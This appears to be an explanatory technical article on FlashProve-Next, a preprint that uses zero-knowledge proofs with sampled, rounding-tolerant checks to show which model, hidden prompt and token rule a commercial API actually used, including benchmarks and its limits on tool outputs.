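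In September, *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rated 20 ways to monitor, verify or control the use of AI models, based on evidence from four vendors. Fifteen rely on technology already in commercial use, though Ansari finds none adequate against a well-resourced state that runs the model itself. The top rating requires that a major provider use the technology in production, which FlashProve and Sable would not meet. They fit the description of the next level, "near-term", for technology that exists but needs integration or scaling up, which Ansari expects to take two to three years.

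For now, companies that need to show an auditor what a model did usually rely on logs. noze gives the example of Amazon Bedrock, a service that hosts models from several developers, where logging is off until the customer enables it. The log then records each request and response, but not which weights produced the response.

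## FlashProve-Next and API responses with tool calls, November 2026

To use FlashProve or Sable, a provider has to serve the integer model that these systems prove. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 replies from conventional floating-point inference matched FlashProve's integer model at every position. FlashProve-Next, a preprint by the independent researcher Song, aims to prove the floating-point run itself. Despite its name, it is a separate project from Anthropic's FlashProve.

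The design is for closed commercial APIs, where the provider adds hidden instructions and the model may write hidden reasoning, choose its tokens at random, call tools partway through, and continue over several turns. Song includes all of this in the proved statement. To make that feasible, the proof checks only a random sample of the computation and allows for rounding errors.

### Committing to the deployed configuration

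Before serving any requests, the provider publishes a short value called the model_id. It is a hash of several commitments, which together fix:

- the weights, bit for bit as the provider deploys them, and their number formats
- the tokenizer, the templates that assemble the model's input, and the hidden prompts
- the rule for choosing tokens and the secret key behind the random choices
- the computing cost of each operation and the rounding error it may have

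The provider also publishes a setup proof, which shows that these commitments are well formed. For Qwen3-0.6B, an open model with 596 million parameters, the proof took about an hour to make and a minute to check.

Every later proof refers to the model_id, so the provider can't secretly switch to a prompt that tells the model to reason less. Users learn that the prompt is the committed one, but not what it says. If the provider changes the prompt, it has to publish a new model_id, but it can reuse the weight commitments.

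Sable's proofs gradually reveal the weights because each one discloses some of the encoded values. In Song's design, the prover checks these values inside the zero-knowledge proof. The verifier sees which positions the prover checked but not their contents, so collecting more proofs doesn't help anyone recover the weights.

### Tool results as separate segments

The provider builds the model's input from five types of segment: control text, ordinary text, placeholders for images and other media, tool results, and hidden history from earlier turns. It has to split each segment into tokens separately so that a tool result can't be mistaken for control text.

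Tokenizing a tool result separately from the surrounding text also ensures that its tokens depend only on the tool's text. Suppose a template ends with a dollar sign and the price lookup returns "57". A tokenizer that processed both together might produce the single token "$57", and a different template would give different tokens for the same result.

The design handles tools differently depending on who runs them. If the user's own software runs the lookup, the model's call ends the response and the user sends the result, "57", back in the next request, which is public. If the provider runs the tool, the response alternates between model text and tool results, and the results can stay private. The provider must commit to them before it learns which parts of the computation the proof will sample.

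Many APIs let developers specify a format for the model's output, such as a tool call with a single field for the stock symbol. The proof then checks that the format allowed every token in the response. It also checks the segments, the hidden prompt and the links between turns. All of these checks are done in full, not on a sample.

### Linking hidden state between turns

Some APIs return the model's hidden reasoning to the client in encrypted form, and the client sends it back with the next request. Without a link between turns, the provider could change a hidden note from "57" to "75" before the model reads it again.

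After each turn, the provider therefore publishes a state value. Leaving out a few technical fields, the value for turn 2 is

S₂ = H(model_id, session, 2, S₁, request, response, hidden history, random value),

where the request, response and history enter as hashes. In turn 3, the proof opens S₂ privately and checks that the model received the same history, so the altered note would fail.

The response has to contain S₂, but S₂ includes a hash of the response. Song solves this circular dependency by dividing the response into a core and an envelope. The core contains the answer, the reason it ended and the token counts. The envelope contains the state value, the encrypted history and the proof's identifier. The provider hashes only the core, then adds the envelope.

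The client still has to keep the latest state value it has verified. Otherwise, the provider could return to an earlier turn or continue two versions of the same conversation.

### Checking a block within a rounding tolerance

While the model runs, software records the inputs and outputs of every matrix multiplication and attention operation. The provider then commits to these values in a hash tree. Each value has one place in the tree, so the operation that produces it and the operations that read it must use the same number.

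A block is one of these operations together with the small steps that follow it. To prove a block, the prover recalculates its result from the recorded inputs and the committed weights, then shows that the recorded output is close enough to that result. For example, if the recalculated value is 10.03 and the model stores its results in bf16, a 16-bit format, the nearest number it can store is 10. Rounding to bf16 changes a number by at most 1/256 of its size, here about 0.039, so 10 passes. If a copy of the model that takes less compute had produced 10.5, the check would fail.

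The prover calculates each tolerance from the sizes of the numbers in the sum, because a fixed percentage would not work. If a block adds 1,000 and −999, the result is 1, but an error of 0.01% in the first number changes that result by 10%.

Rounding errors don't accumulate from one check to the next because each check starts from the inputs the model actually used. Checking only at the end of each layer would take less computation but would be useless. On Qwen3-0.6B, the typical tolerance for a whole layer was 7.2 × 10⁸⁷ times the change the layer made, so practically any output would have passed.

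The proof checks token choices in a similar way. It recalculates the model's scores for a sampled position and applies the committed rule, using random draws that depend on the secret key and on fresh random numbers from the client and provider. Hidden reasoning and tool arguments count as generated tokens, like the visible answer. The scores also have a tolerance, so more than one token may occasionally pass.

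Honest runs must never fall outside the tolerance, because each failed proof would reveal something about the hidden computation.

### Why the proof needs 315 samples

Lim and Yong (2026) had already tried sampling with an integer model in *Seal, Then Sample*. They divided a run of Llama-2-70B into 163 chunks and committed to the values passing between them. They then proved five chunks: the two connected to the prompt and the answer, and three chosen at random from the other 161. This took 1,259 seconds. If exactly one of those 161 chunks is wrong, the chance that the proof includes it is 3/161, or 1.9%. The commitments prevent the provider from later changing the values in an unsampled chunk, but they don't show that the values are correct.

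Song takes many more samples and makes the weaker claim that bad operations account for less than half of the compute. Operations that use more compute are more likely to be sampled. If bad operations account for half of the compute, one sample misses them with probability 0.5, and k samples all miss them with probability 0.5ᵏ, which is 1 in 1,024 for 10 samples and about one in a million for 20.

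A hash of the provider's commitments determines the sample, so the provider could keep changing a random value in the commitments until the sample missed every bad block. Twenty samples might be enough if the provider had only one attempt, but Lim and Yong measured 12.5 milliseconds per attempt on GPT-2. At that speed, a provider with half its computation bad would need about 13 seconds on average to get past 10 samples, and less than four hours to get past 20.

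The default settings therefore allow for 2⁶⁴ attempts over the provider's lifetime and require the total chance of success to stay below 2⁻⁴⁰, or about one in a trillion:

1. If k samples miss with probability 2⁻ᵏ, then 2⁶⁴ attempts succeed with a total probability of at most 2⁶⁴⁻ᵏ. Keeping this at or below 2⁻⁴⁰ requires 104 samples.
2. Half of the permitted error is reserved for other parts of the proof. The limit for sampling is therefore 2⁻⁴¹, which requires 105 samples.
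3. The proof takes 105 samples from each of three pools: computation on text the model read, computation on text it wrote, and its token choices. The total is 315.

The separate pools prevent a long prompt from hiding a bad answer. With a 10,000-token prompt and a 500-token answer, the answer accounts for only about 5% of the computation. In a single pool, a provider could use a cheap model for the whole answer and remain far below the 50% threshold.

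The proof needs fewer samples if someone else supplies a random number after the provider has committed to the run. For this mode, Song allows 2³⁰ attempts and a total error of 2⁻²⁰, about one in a million. The same calculation gives 51 samples per pool, or 153 in total. The client or auditor must record the commitment before releasing the random number, or the provider could change its commitment after seeing the number.

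### What a provider can change under the default threshold

According to Song, the guarantee still allows every response to pass at the default settings when the provider skips almost half of the committed cost in a pool or replaces almost half of the tokens the model generated.

This is the limit of the formal guarantee. A particular proof is harder to pass, because every sampled check must succeed. If 49% of a pool were bad, the probability that 105 samples would all miss the bad part is 0.51¹⁰⁵, or about 2⁻¹⁰². Small changes are much more likely to go undetected. If 1% were bad, the chance of missing it in one attempt would be 35%. If the provider changed one token in 1,000, which in an agent run could be the number of shares to buy, the chance would be 90%.

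A lower threshold gives more protection but makes proving slower. At 10%, the proof needs 691 samples per pool, or 2,073 in all, and Song estimates that proving would take 6.6 times as long. Even then, a single changed token in 1,000 would have about a 50% chance of going undetected.

The default suits the more common ways of saving money, which affect most of the computation. On Qwen3-0.6B, substituting a smaller model made 82% of the computation bad, and storing the weights in 4 bits made 68% bad. The full design also counts computation as bad if any operation that fed into it, up to three steps back, fails its check, which raises both figures to 100%. The prototype applies this rule only one step back.

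### Measured proofs and false rejections

The three tests below cover complete responses. The total includes preparation, such as building the computation to be proved.

| Model | Samples | GPU | Proving | Total | Proof size | Time to verify |
|---|---:|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 315 | RTX 4070 Ti SUPER | 3,752 s | 3,878 s | 149.8 MB | 12.0 s |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 153, with an outside random number | RTX 6000D | 450.2 s | 569.8 s | 8.4 MB | 10.8 s |
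| Qwen3-4B | 6 | RTX 6000D | 160.3 s | 273.0 s | 8.4 MB | 7.2 s |

The 315-sample test used a transcript of only 152 tokens: an 11-token hidden prompt, a 15-token question, 116 tokens of hidden reasoning and a 10-token answer. The test also fell slightly short of the stated security level, because it used 150 queries in one cryptographic check and Song later raised the requirement to 168.

The 450.2-second test used the weaker 153-sample mode, a different GPU and a newer prover, so the results don't show how much of the speedup came from each change. In that test, the model reached its token limit before it finished reasoning, so only the slower test covers a completed hidden chain of thought followed by an answer.

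The test on Qwen3-4B shows that the prover can handle a model with 4 billion parameters, but six samples give little security. Only two of them covered token choices, so if half the tokens in a response were substituted, the samples would miss all the substitutions one time in four.

In a test on Qwen3-30B-A3B, a 30-billion-parameter model, the proof took 1.49 seconds to generate and 23.4 milliseconds to check. It covered only small pieces of matrix multiplications with public weights, and didn't link them to the model's answer. The measurements for the 20-turn agent session cover recording and hashing the run, but not proving it.

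Sampling has not yet reduced the overhead below that of proving everything. The total time was 1,009 times the inference time in the first test and 103 times in the second. Help Net Security reports that FlashProve proves the whole integer computation with an overhead of about 72 times. That figure is relative to an efficient server handling many requests. Song suggests proving at most 1% of responses, which would still roughly double the computing needed to serve all of them.

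In tests of honest runs, none of 392,928 blocks from two small models fell outside its rounding tolerance. A later test of five models on a newer GPU produced no false rejections among 1,846,272 blocks from matrix multiplications and expert layers, or among about 1.96 million rows from other operations.

These results required changing the default settings of PyTorch, the software that ran the models. With the defaults, some long sums used 16-bit intermediate results, and 2,268 of 3,024 rows from two types of matrix multiplication in Qwen3-0.6B exceeded their tolerance. Turning off the 16-bit intermediate results and calculating the final scores in 32 bits slowed vLLM, the serving program, by 1.2% to 2.7%.

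A provider can keep its weights and number formats but must adopt the new rule for choosing tokens, so calling the serving system unmodified is a slight overstatement. The new rule slowed generation by 3.8% to 7.2%. Recording the computation reduced throughput by a further 1.2% to 13.1% on Qwen3-4B. The first version doesn't support requests in which users set their own temperature or other sampling options.

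In a separate test with 12 samples, the verifier accepted an honest proof and rejected 13 dishonest ones. The attacks included changed weights, a different hidden prompt, an altered reply and an old state value.

### What the mathematics establishes

The preprint gives a pen-and-paper proof that the 315-sample protocol is sound and zero-knowledge. The soundness proof assumes that the hash functions and polynomial commitments are secure and that the software correctly translates the rules into the computation to be proved. A second pen-and-paper proof shows that honest runs always pass if each GPU operation stays within its stated rounding error. Tests on particular models and hardware support that condition but can't establish it for every input.

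Song also used Lean to check parts of the argument by computer, including the number of samples for each threshold and the claim that an honestly chosen token always passes when the scores are within tolerance. The Lean proof of the overall security bound assumes that the translation is correct and the polynomial commitments are secure, so a missing constraint in the proof software could still let a false response through.

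The newer prover behind the 450.2-second result doesn't yet have a complete proof of zero knowledge. The rounding limits also haven't been proved for some newer architectures that replace ordinary attention with a running summary of the text.

### Tool results without proof of their source

The design explicitly excludes the truth of external tool outputs from what it proves. It also doesn't prove where a result came from when the provider runs the tool. The provider could enter "75" as the result of a lookup that returned "57", and the committed model would correctly read and report 75. Checking more samples wouldn't reveal the change, because the model's computation contains no error.

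zkAgent would catch this substitution because Wang and colleagues require a zkTLS or zkVM subproof for each observation. FlashProve-Next has the advantage on the model side, with hidden prompts, random token choices and floating-point inference in the statement, but it lacks this connection to the tools.

The difference matters less when the user runs the tool, because the user knows what the lookup returned and the public request prevents the provider from changing that result. Anyone else who later receives the conversation would still need evidence from the source, because the user could have invented the result.

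The two approaches could be combined by using a shared hash to link each zkTLS result to the tool segment the model read. The proof would have to check every link in full, because a price takes up only a token or two and a random sample could easily miss it.
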